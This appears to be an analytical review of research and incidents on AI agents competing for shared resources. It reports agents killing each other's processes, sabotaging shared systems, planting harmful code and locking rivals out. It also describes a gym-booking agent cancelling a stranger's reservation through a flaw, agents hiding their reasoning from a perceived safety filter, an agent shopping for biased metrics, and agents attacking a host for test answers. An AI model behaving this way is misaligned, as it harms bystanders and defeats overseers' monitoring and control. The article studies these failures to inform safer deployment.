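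Emails were more often misaligned when the sender was short of stock, meaning that its inventory was in the lowest quarter for that run. The odds ratio was 1.58, where 1 would mean no difference. If 12 of every 100 emails were misaligned without a shortage, the odds would be 12 to 88, and multiplying them by 1.58 would give about 18 misaligned emails in 100. The 95 percent interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 1.09, a small increase in the odds, to 2.29, slightly more than double.

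Li and colleagues then repeated the analysis with two other language models as judges. They also repeated it counting only the 192 emails that all three judges had flagged.

| Who decided that an email was misaligned | Odds ratio for low stock | 95 percent interval | Misaligned emails in 100, if normally 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.36 | 0.94 to 1.97 | 16 |
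| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.31 | 0.90 to 1.92 | 15 |
| All three agreed | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.70 | 13 |

Only the first interval excludes 1. The last one still includes increases of up to 70 percent in the odds, so it doesn't rule out an effect of low stock. But counting fewer emails would by itself mostly widen the interval, and the estimate also moved most of the way to 1. The link therefore depends heavily on emails that only some judges considered misaligned.

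In an exploratory breakdown, low stock was strongly linked to manipulation (an odds ratio of 8.61, though the interval runs from 2.60 to 39.15) but had almost no link to false claims (1.07). When judges disagreed about how to interpret an email, they mostly disagreed about manipulation, which includes creating artificial urgency. An agent with empty shelves has an honest reason to sound urgent, so judges could have flagged some emails as manipulation when the need was real.

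The link also held when an email counted as misaligned if at least two of the three judges flagged it. It held again when Li and colleagues compared each agent with itself at other times (odds ratio 1.51), so a tendency for badly behaved agents to run out of stock can't fully explain it. But agents short of stock probably also send more requests for help, which offer more chances to manipulate than routine updates do. Li and colleagues didn't vary stock levels experimentally, so the data can't show whether shortages make agents more inclined to misbehave or just give them more opportunities.

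The false claims could reflect dishonesty or carelessness. Li and colleagues had summaries of the sender's reasoning for 131 emails with false claims, and the main judge found no clear intention to mislead in any of them. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records. If shortage made agents careless, false claims should have increased along with manipulation, but they apparently did not.

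Low stock also doesn't always mean scarcity in the sense of rivals wanting more than exists. An agent could run low because it ordered too late, even if its suppliers had plenty. Falling revenue, another kind of pressure, had no detectable link with misaligned emails, but only 196 emails had enough sales history to test this.

The other agent's past behaviour predicted misaligned replies more reliably than stock levels did. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the last five emails from the other agent had been misaligned. This association held in every check Li and colleagues ran. If one agent's bad behaviour does cause another's, the effects of a brief shortage could outlast it, because agents would keep responding to each other after stock recovered.

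The differences between models were larger still. The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5 percent for the best model to 38.1 percent for the worst, an odds ratio of about 17. Comparing the two extremes exaggerates the typical difference, and some models sent very few emails. Even so, the choice of model seems to matter much more than whether it is short of stock. More capable models behaved neither better nor worse, and versions from the same company differed more from each other than the company averages did.

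### Scarcity, the prompt or the model?

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis et al., 2026) also reports that three leading models achieved substantially different levels of group welfare across three social dilemmas when each played against copies of itself. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) suggests that models may differ because they follow fixed habits more than they respond to incentives. In its experiments, models played with scripted partners who made every contribution to a common goal a waste, yet no model switched to contributing nothing. Two kept contributing even after the outcome was settled.

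Such habits would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly reacted to scarcity in *Survival at Any Cost?*. They would also make a well-behaved model dependable in a shortage, but Haiku's survival rate shows that such a model does not necessarily succeed.

But the model's share of the variation depends on what researchers choose to vary. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, the model accounts for 96 percent of the variation when 11 very different models are compared under one prompt. In the same kind of breakdown for the two models that also received the lines about guilt, the prompt accounts for about 76 percent, the level of supply for 16 percent and the model for less than 1 percent. The model's share is so small here because Mohammadi and Yavari deliberately chose two models that behaved badly.

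In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a game about a shared environment sometimes deceived each other without permission to lie, and did so more often when the instructions explicitly allowed lying.

In an informal test described in *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats told five GPT-5.6 agents to live as long as possible and let them draw output tokens from a common pool. In one version, each agent started with 5,000 tokens and had a random 64-character name. The agents raced for the pool but later left each other cooperative notes. In another version, they started with 2,000 tokens, had short names such as "agent-1", and had to sign their messages in a public file. One agent then took 1,750 tokens from another. Scarcity was not the only difference, because a thief had to give the victim's name, and the short names and signed messages made that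 easier. The test can't show which change mattered, and a single informal demonstration is weak evidence of how common such theft is.

Scarcity is the weakest of the three influences in these studies, but the studies may underestimate it. The shortages were often mild or badly matched to what agents needed, and some of the harshest killed agents before they could do much. A pilot for *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation designed partly to test whether scarcity erodes agents' stated moral limits, also had too many deaths, and too few agents, to confirm anything. Most of the models in the survival games are also several generations old. In the vending-machine study, which used more recent models, the link between low stock and worse behavior is modest and uncertain.

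On this evidence, the choice of model matters most when the candidates differ widely, and the prompt matters most once a company has chosen a badly behaved model. Companies control both, but a shortage may come without warning. Qwen's violations rose from 1.8 to 20.8 under the same instructions, which is a good reason to test an agent with its real prompt both when resources are plentiful and when they are short.

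## What have AI agents done when they collided on working systems?

Researchers told agents in the survival games that they could kill or steal, but agents on working computers have attacked rivals without being told they could. Three cases from 2026 are described in enough detail to compare. In the first, agents shared an allowance by accident. The second was an experiment in which agents received contradictory orders, and the third involved a personal assistant and the waiting list for a gym class.

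### Mathematics agents on a shared allowance

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and the results of safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports that the company set Mythos 5 agents to work on mathematics problems. The software that launched them was slightly faulty and sometimes started several agents in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and API rate limits.

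Many of the agents ended other agents' processes and tried to protect their own. Some disguised their processes or launched decoys, and some left a program running in the background to shut down duplicates.

At least some of the agents wrongly thought an automatic safety filter was reading their reasoning and shutting down processes that used certain keywords, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". A collision between agents had led them to hide their reasoning from what they took to be a safety measure. That may be more worrying than the shutdowns, because developers read agents' reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

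Anthropic found the episode by automatically monitoring most of its internal traffic, which includes ordinary work and test runs. It calls such "turf wars" very rare and observed only one, which involved many agents. Other misbehaviour, such as getting around restrictions to finish a task, appeared in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's monitored responses, and agents ended each other's processes even less often.

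These figures don't show how likely agents are to fight once they share an allowance, because most agents in the traffic probably weren't sharing one. If only one response in 100,000 came from agents that shared an allowance by accident, and every one of those agents fought, fighting would still look very rare.

The system card doesn't explain why the agents attacked, but the rate limit is an obvious motive. If ten agents share an allowance equally, ending one process raises the share of all nine survivors, including the attacker, by only 11 percent. An agent that leaves a program running to end every duplicate can get the whole allowance, ten times its original share, with almost no extra effort. In the Gathering game, by contrast, a player had to chase and aim at its rival for every removal.

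Another possible motive is protecting the shared files. An agent whose files keep changing has a reason to stop whatever is changing them, even if there is plenty of quota.

### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. In each episode, researchers started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, written in Python. The researchers told each copy to move this backend to a different language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

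Every model's agents quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. While protecting their own work, they began to sabotage each other by disabling accounts, repeatedly shutting down programs, and planting harmful code that looked like another agent's work.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | An agent ended the conflict by locking others out |
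| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part any longer |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a resolution, such as standing down |
| No settlement | The conflict was still going on when the episode ended |

With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never reached a settlement. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

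The 98 percent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. Anthropic counts as truces some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which one agent first won by force, and the agents then undid the lockout and agreed on a truce. On a live system, the owner could already have lost customers or data during an hour of sabotage before the truce. Anthropic also notes that models that are better at carrying out tasks can use force sooner and aren't necessarily better at coordinating.

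Agents could call truces once they recognised that the others were following conflicting orders rather than attacking out of hostility. They left apologies alongside the code, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that it had behaved badly itself.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead agreed to compare how well the application performed in each language and let the winner have the backend. In the episode Anthropic describes, the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, expected to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and warned itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost and gave up the backend.

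The contest stopped the fighting, but it couldn't show which language the owner wanted. A company might prefer a slower TypeScript backend because its staff can maintain it. The losing agents also abandoned their users' instructions under a deal that no user had approved. A contest like this is defensible as a stopgap if the agents keep all three versions and a person can overturn the result. Without those safeguards, it is better to stop and ask a human, as some agents did.

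### A place on a gym waiting list

In the third case, a man wanted a place in his gym's popular morning classes. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) places the gym in Melbourne, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the incident to 30 April. The man's assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, separate software that lets a language model act as an agent.

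The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, and that the booking software didn't check whose reservation a user was cancelling. It cancelled the place of the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved the man from fourth to third. When he asked the agent to undo this, it replied that it couldn't add the person back.

News reports disagree about the order of events. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the man asked to move up the list, and the agent then looked for a way and removed the stranger. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that by the time he asked, the agent had already removed the stranger while testing what it could do. In a message quoted in Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, the agent described the removal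 as a test and said the man had "already" moved up. This fits The Next Web's version slightly better, although the agent could have run the test in response to his request.

If Axios is right, the agent went too far in carrying out an instruction. The Australian government's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), takes this view and calls the incident specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user meant. If The Next Web is right, the agent had not been told to move up the list and cancelled a stranger's place to find out whether it could. The man did not approve the removal in either version.

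The evidence for the removal comes mainly from the man and the messages he showed to ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster. The AI Incident Database identifies him as Andrew Bird. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird writes that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, but he does not say that it did. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had commented when Engadget published its report. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the man works for a company that sells AI products, which is a reason for some caution because stories about powerful agents can also serve as advertising. The story is still plausible, because failing to check who is making a request is a common software flaw.

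The agent's two discoveries led to different kinds of competition. Booking months ahead broke the gym's rules and used up places before other members could ask for them, which is exploitative resource competition. Cancelling the stranger's place was aggression in the narrow sense. It gained the man little, because the people in second and third place also moved up, and the agent would have had to remove both of them to put him at the top.

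Bird also writes that the agent drafted an email to the software company explaining the flaw it had found and suggesting fixes, but only after he told it to.

### What caused each collision?

To separate the causes, it helps to ask what would have prevented the harm if the agents themselves had stayed the same.

The mathematics agents needed separate directories and separate allowances. A much larger shared allowance might also have been enough, if they were competing for the rate limit. They all worked for the same company, which presumably wanted every problem solved, so their conflict was miscoordination in the Cooperative AI Foundation's sense.

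More resources wouldn't have helped the backend agents. With three times the computing power, they could have rewritten the code faster, but they would still have had three incompatible orders for one backend. This was a conflict because the agents disagreed about what the result should be. If this happened in a real company, the people who gave the orders would have made the original mistake.

In the gym case, one missing check made the removal possible. Scarcity played a part, because with a larger class there would have been no waiting list and nothing for the man to ask for. But nearly everyone on a waiting list would like to move up, and places normally go in order of arrival, which the missing check let one side ignore.

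So only the mathematics episode is plainly about a resource that agents use up. It fits the Gathering results, but it is a single episode in a faulty setup, and the shared files may have mattered as much as the rate limit. Counting all three cases as evidence that scarcity makes deployed agents violent would be a mistake.

Agents that meet by accident may also help each other. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's commentary for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber-security tasks. The agents found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal system, and used it to exchange methods while attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get the answers to their tests. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 agents from different runs coordinated through public code repositories.

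These agents lost little by helping each other because sharing an answer or a method doesn't use it up, whereas the mathematics agents were all drawing on one allowance. This difference may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI thinks its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work as assistants to a coordinating agent. The people who own the systems may not find this kind of cooperation any better than a fight, since the OpenAI agents used it to attack another company.

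### Not knowing about the others

Mythos 5 agents fought in the mathematics episode but nearly always reached a truce in the backend experiment. The two cases differ in many ways, including the number of agents. They may also have involved different versions of the model, since Anthropic used several preliminary versions of Mythos 5 internally before its release. The agents' beliefs probably mattered. The backend agents eventually recognised that they were dealing with other agents that had their own orders, while a mathematics agent that blamed a safety filter saw nobody to negotiate with.

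Ignorance also encourages agents to assume the worst. When an agent finds its work reversed, the cause could be, for example, a software fault, a colleague with a different plan or an attacker. The backend agents quickly concluded that they were being deliberately obstructed, which became true once they started to retaliate. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

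Agents behaved very differently in another of Anthropic's experiments, in which they knew about each other from the start and had a common goal. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted proposed changes to the shared code for the group to merge.

When agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 built games, they worked on the same files, and their changes often conflicted. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both groups merged only a small fraction. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent worked on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while widely sharing files. All the models built bad games, but Anthropic reports no sabotage.

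Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflict in a way that resembles niche separation. Agents that had their own files had little reason to interfere with each other. The same two models sabotaged their rivals in the backend experiment, where there was only one backend and the agents could not separate. Compatible goals may explain the difference just as well as knowledge of the other agents does, because the two experiments differed in both.

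An agent that doesn't know about a rival may still know that its action is wrong. According to the June system card, Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. In some of these cases, measurements of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised the action as a transgression while carrying it out. Telling such an agent about its rivals might correct a misunderstanding but leave it still willing to use force.

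### Copies of one model

The agents in the mathematics episode were all copies of Mythos 5, and each backend episode used three copies of a single model. Anthropic finds that copies in similar situations tend to act alike. When 30 agents started work on an early version of the fantasy game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their line of work the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which reduced everyone's rewards. In other experiments, copies flooded a job queue with requests and moved their prices together.

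This similarity makes collisions more likely, because copies tend to want the same file or tool at the same time. It also makes them react to a collision in the same way. In the Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 4 and a fighting cost of 10, the mixed population averaged a payoff of 1.2. The average is −3 if every agent is a copy that fights, and 2 if every copy backs down. A population of copies can therefore do better or much worse than a mixed one, depending on the disposition they share.

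The truces among Mythos 5 agents may partly reflect this. A truce requires all three agents to agree, and an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the other two. If one of the three were a different model that agreed to truces only half the time, at most about half of the episodes could end in a truce. Anthropic didn't report any episodes with mixed models, so the 98 percent figure is weak evidence of what would happen if a Mythos 5 agent met an agent from another company.

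Anderson worries about the opposite case, in which something in a shared environment triggers bad behaviour in many copies at once. An agent that monitors others should therefore be a different model, preferably from a different family, so that it is less likely to fail along with them.

### Administrator rights

Backend agents had administrator rights, so they could lock each other out. One Mythos Preview agent noted that it could revoke the other two agents' access. It called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless conflict that would leave the system unusable.

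Without administrator rights, the agents could still have kept replacing each other's versions of the backend, so these rights probably affected how the conflict ended more than whether it began. Removing them could make some conflicts go on forever where one agent would otherwise have won by force, although those conflicts might do less damage and leave every agent able to ask for help.

The mathematics agents may not have needed special rights to end each other's programs. Most operating systems let a program end others that run under the same user account, so agents that share a workspace can have this ability by default. At the gym, a flaw let an ordinary member's agent remove people, which only staff should have been able to do, but the agent could not restore them. The backend agents could reverse a lockout, which is how some episodes that began with force ended in a truce.

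Narrower permissions would therefore limit the damage in all three cases, but they wouldn't supply more quota or decide which language a company wants.

### Later tests

Anthropic's experiment doesn't show how much ignorance, similarity and administrator rights each contributed, because all three were present in every backend episode. The later system cards don't appear to fill this gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, list their multi-agent tests under capabilities, which measure how well a team of agents completes a task. Neither lists a dedicated test of what agents do when they find a rival on the same system. Anderson made a similar complaint in August, noting that Vending-Bench Arena was almost the only multi-agent test in any system card.

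The summaries of the two later cards list no new conflicts between agents among the findings from internal monitoring. The September summary reports very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched helper agents with their permission checks turned off. Nobody has linked this to conflicts between agents, but a helper without those checks could do more harm if it encountered a competing agent.

A better test would repeat the backend experiment while changing one condition at a time. Some agents would be told about the others at the start, some would lack administrator rights, and some groups would mix models from different companies. If one sentence about the other agents prevented most of the sabotage, companies could make many collisions less dangerous by telling each agent who else is at work, but they would have to rely on separating the agents if the sabotage continued.

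## Why can agents with no hostile intent overload a shared resource?

The agents in Anthropic's backend experiment fought because they had incompatible orders, but agents can overload a shared resource even when their orders are compatible. Overload occurs when simultaneous demand exceeds capacity, so a service that could handle every agent's calls over a day can still fail if too many arrive in the same second. The agents would all do better if they spread out their calls, but each has to choose without knowing what the others will do.

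*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) presents this as a puzzle named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go to the bar, which is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. They know only how many came in past weeks. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because all 100 go if they expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they expect a crowd.

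Arthur simulated people who each had their own small set of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", and followed whichever rule had lately been most accurate. Attendance kept swinging but averaged 60. If most people expected a crowd for a while, few came, and more people switched to rules that predicted low attendance. This correction works only if people use different rules. Kets notes in *The Costs of Miscoordination* that any steady state in this problem must involve lasting differences between people.

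Challet and Zhang's *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* simplified the puzzle into the minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. With 1,001 players, up to 500 can win, but a lopsided round may have only one winner. When Challet and Zhang repeatedly replaced the worst player with an exact copy of the best, the population filled with clones and produced "tremendous waste". When copying sometimes introduced a new strategy, the swings in the number of players on each side shrank.

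### Seven agents and two places

Suppose seven agents share a service that can handle two requests per round. To match average demand to capacity, each agent tries with probability 2/7, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k agents try is:

P(k) = [7! / (k!(7 − k)!)] × (2/7)ᵏ × (5/7)⁷⁻ᵏ

By this calculation, no agent tries to use the service in 9.5 percent of rounds, one tries in 26.6 percent and two try in 31.9 percent. In the remaining 32 percent, three or more try and the service overloads. If an overloaded round serves nobody, the service completes on average 0.266 × 1 + 0.319 × 2, or about 0.9 requests per round.

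If the agents are copies that always make the same decision, but still try in 2/7 of rounds, overload becomes slightly rarer, at 29 percent of rounds. But whenever one copy tries, all seven do, so the service never completes a request.

| How the agents decide | Rounds with overload | Served per round if overload stops the service | Served per round if the service takes two and refuses the rest |
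|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 32% | 0.90 | 1.54 |
| All alike | 29% | 0 | 0.57 |
| Taking turns, two at a time | 0% | 2 | 2 |

Changing the odds hardly helps independent agents. The best probability is about 0.24, which raises the first figure from 0.90 to only 0.94.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for how similarity affects demand. If N agents each try with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, then:

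variance of demand = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

In the example, the variance is 1.4 for independent agents and 10 for agents that always agree. Correlation makes overload slightly less frequent here but much more severe, since an overloaded round involves 3.4 agents on average if they are independent and seven if they always agree. The overload rate alone can therefore be misleading. Mori and Johnson conclude that correlation makes overload more likely, which is often true but not in this example.

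### Does sophistication make overload worse?

The physicist Neil Johnson had seven AI agents compete for a resource with between one and six places. Each agent used a language model with 124 to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model took recent demand as a string of numbers and predicted the next one. Code outside the model turned this prediction into a probability that demand would fit within capacity. Some agents tended to follow the forecast, trying for a place when demand would probably fit, and others tended to do the opposite. An agent scored a point if it tried and there was room, or if it held back and there was an overload. Otherwise it lost a point.

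*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) compared agents at five levels of sophistication. Level 1 agents were identical and did not learn, and level 2 added learning. Level 3 agents used different models but did not learn, level 4 added learning, and level 5 also let agents form groups with others of similar tendencies.

With fewer than four places, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most, while levels 4 and 5 also did badly. With four or more places, levels 4 and 5 did best. The crossover came when capacity was about half the number of agents, and Johnson found the same pattern with 11 and 15 agents.

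Johnson attributes the crossover to group size. Agents at level 5 usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent in neither group. A group of three is too big for two places but fits into four. Grouping also prevents all seven agents from moving together. In the 15-agent version, grouping reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points with six places but increased it by 8.9 points with ten. Johnson recommends identical, cheap software for seven electric cars sharing two chargers, and diverse models that learn for seven cars sharing five.

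The advice for two chargers is poorly supported. Level 1 is a calculation for independent coin flips, not a test of identical language models, and the odds are already set to capacity divided by the number of agents, as in the first row of the table above. Agents at the other levels never learn the capacity. A designer who knows the right odds and can make the cars decide independently has already solved much of the problem.

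The crossover may also have little to do with sophistication. At levels 4 and 5, the agents' tendencies start out evenly spread between always following the forecast and always opposing it. A forecast that attracts the followers keeps the opponents away, and the reverse. If the models' forecasts agree, average demand therefore starts at half the population, or 3.5 agents, whatever the capacity. Seven fair coins have the same average, and they produce the same crossover:

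| Places | Overload if each agent tries with the matching odds | Overload if each agent flips a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Agents that flip fair coins overload the resource more often than agents using the matching odds when there are up to three places, and less often when there are four or more. With one place, the coin-flipping agents overload it in 94 percent of rounds, close to the 91.5 percent that Johnson found at level 5. With five or six places, they rarely overload it because they leave places empty. Johnson likewise notes that demand at level 5 stayed around three or four when there was room for more.

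Johnson also reports that some individuals did well while the group failed. With one place, level 5 agents that followed the forecast won 84.2 percent of the time, counting it as a win when an agent held back from an overload. Only 8.5 percent of rounds had no overload, so at least 75 of those 84 percentage points came from correctly predicting a crowd and staying away, and these agents rarely got the resource.

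Outside code also formed the groups, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form them on their own. Johnson defends the tiny models as realistic for cars and medical devices that run without a reliable internet connection. But these models only predicted digits, whereas a current agent could reason about capacity or suggest taking turns.

### The same game with larger models

Mori and Johnson ran a similar game with commercial models and told the agents how many players and places there were. With four agents and two places, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds. Smaller models did so in 53.8 percent, and agents choosing by independent coin flips would do so in 31.25 percent. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models reason more alike and so make the same choices.

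Similarity can't fully explain the larger models' result, because the agents also asked too often. They overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, and an overload takes at least three of the four agents, so average demand must have been at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2, for only two places. The scoring, which was the same as in Johnson's experiment, encouraged this by penalising an agent for holding back when there was room. If four self-interested agents choose independently, and none can do better by changing only its own odds of trying, each tries about 65 percent of the time and they overload the resource in 57 percent of rounds. By that standard, the smaller models behaved about as expected and only the larger ones did worse.

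Even the difference between large and small models is uncertain because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities the prompts gave the agents. With three agents and one place, overload ranged from 25 percent for cautious agents to 89 percent for optimistic ones.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the 72.5 percent. At that rate, agents must have taken part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds on average. Yet 19 of the 20 agents in the large-model runs with four players belonged to a behavioural cluster whose members took part in one in only 21 percent of rounds.

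### Copies that choose alike

Experiments that measure similarity directly provide better evidence of it. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, and some earned one for giving a different answer. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

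| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Rewarded for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Rewarded for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

On average, copies that were trying to differ matched about 25 percent of the time, as often as two partners choosing at random from four cities. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure thing. They did better when told to write a long list of answers and choose one at random. Results varied widely between models. When trying to differ, copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93 percent of the time and copies of DeepSeek-R1 only 11 percent.

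Anthropic saw the same tendency in open-ended work. When it asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have discussed their plans first. In a writing workshop, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

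*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes the case closest to the seven-agent example. Four copies of a model each decided whether to take part in a task, and the group's goal was for about a third of them to do so. The prompts also contained a long identifier made of digits and letters, with no stated purpose. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash usually behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

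This works well if each agent has its own random identifier. When all four agents had the same identifier, each still took part about a third of the time, but all four made the same choice in 91 percent of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88 percent of the Gemini groups. With independent choices, that would have happened in about a fifth of the groups. The penalty for missing the target was 3.5 to 3.8 times as high as with independent choices, and higher than if nobody had taken part. Checking one agent at a time would not have revealed the problem, because each agent's rate was about right.

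Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently helped only partly, since 61 and 69 percent of the groups were still unanimous. Different identifiers could also fail when they began with the same timestamp, as many real ones do. They then all counted as low numbers, and more than 90 percent of agents took part.

Groups of agents can also make the opposite mistake and underuse a shared resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that agents may leave capacity idle even when they all have evidence that it has increased.

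### The flooded job queue

In these games, an agent can try only once per round. Real programs have no such limit, so an agent that fails to get a place can send requests more often. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they soon started background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000.

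A few agents can be enough to overload a shared resource. Eight programs that each send 30 requests a second will together send 2.4 million in under three hours. Each agent also has a reason to send requests faster. If a place opens at a random moment and goes to whoever asks next, an agent that asks 30 times a second will nearly always beat one that asks once a second. If every agent speeds up to that rate, their chances are equal again, but the system has to handle 30 times as many requests. This is a social dilemma like the one on a shared rate limit, and it can arise without any agent intending to harm the others.

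Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system would have accepted if the agents had made requests less often. The 117 accepted jobs may be close to its normal capacity or far below it, so we can't tell how much useful work the excess requests prevented.

### When does diversity help?

In ecological terms, agents that need the same service at the same moment share a niche. Species can occupy separate niches by using a resource at different times, as when one insect visits a flower by day and another at night. Copies of a model tend not to spread out their use in this way, because the same clock, error message or identifier leads them to the same decision.

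Copies of the same model don't always act alike, though. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents started in different places, built up different memories and could talk to others nearby. Some went into the bar while others waited outside, and one repeatedly left to make room. Their different experiences and conversations kept them from all crowding in at once, but attendance still tended to settle slightly above the crowding threshold of 12.

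Using different models reduced accidental matches from 27 to 9 percent in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment. But models from different companies can still tend to make the same choices. When Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models the same identifiers, pairs of models made the same choice in 91 to 95 percent of cases. Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups, but combining these models might not reduce matches much.

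Diversity is harmful when agents need to agree on something, such as which of two servers to meet on or whose turn comes first. Different models made the same choice only 53 percent of the time when rewarded for it, compared with 72 percent for copies of the same model. Copies could therefore share a resource very well if they all followed one rule and had some way to tell themselves apart. For example, seven copies numbered 1 to 7 could take turns in order and fill both places every round.

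Some models can use differences between copies to avoid making the same choice. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of copies in games where both gained by choosing different actions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 on a scale where independent random choice scores 0 and the best joint result scores 1. Copies with identical information can't beat random choice in such a game, so Luna's copies probably used the fact that one was addressed as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. Several smaller models scored below −0.5 because their copies kept making the same choice.

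Numbering the agents isn't enough to coordinate larger groups. When Ezaki and colleagues numbered the agents in groups of four, agents 1 to 4 running GPT-6 Sol took part in 92, 2, 100 and 34 percent of groups. On average, more than two agents took part, although the target was one or two. The agents did not know how many others there were, so they could hardly have worked out a rota.

Giving each agent a private random number was more reliable. In all 768 answers, the three models tested took part exactly when the number was below one-third. However, agents using private random numbers are still only choosing independently at random. That would stop seven agents from all arriving together, but a service with two places would still overload in about a third of rounds. Reducing overloads further requires a way to assign the places, such as a quota or an auction.

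## What do trading algorithms show about machines racing for the same profit?

Trading provides the longest record of automated competitors in real use. Most are specialised programs, not language-model agents. A typical one watches a few prices and trades by a narrow rule, and it can't talk to its competitors or switch to other work. But these programs do compete for a rival resource. In arbitrage, for example, they try to profit when two exchanges briefly quote different prices for the same share. The first program to buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one closes the gap, and the others get nothing.

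### Trading strategies as species

Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, treat each trading strategy as a species and the wealth invested in it as its population, which grows when the strategy reinvests its profits. In their simulated market, three strategies divide their money between a bond that pays 1 percent a year and a stock whose dividends vary:

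- Value investors estimate what the future dividends are worth. They buy the stock when its price is below that value and sell when it is above.
- Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen.
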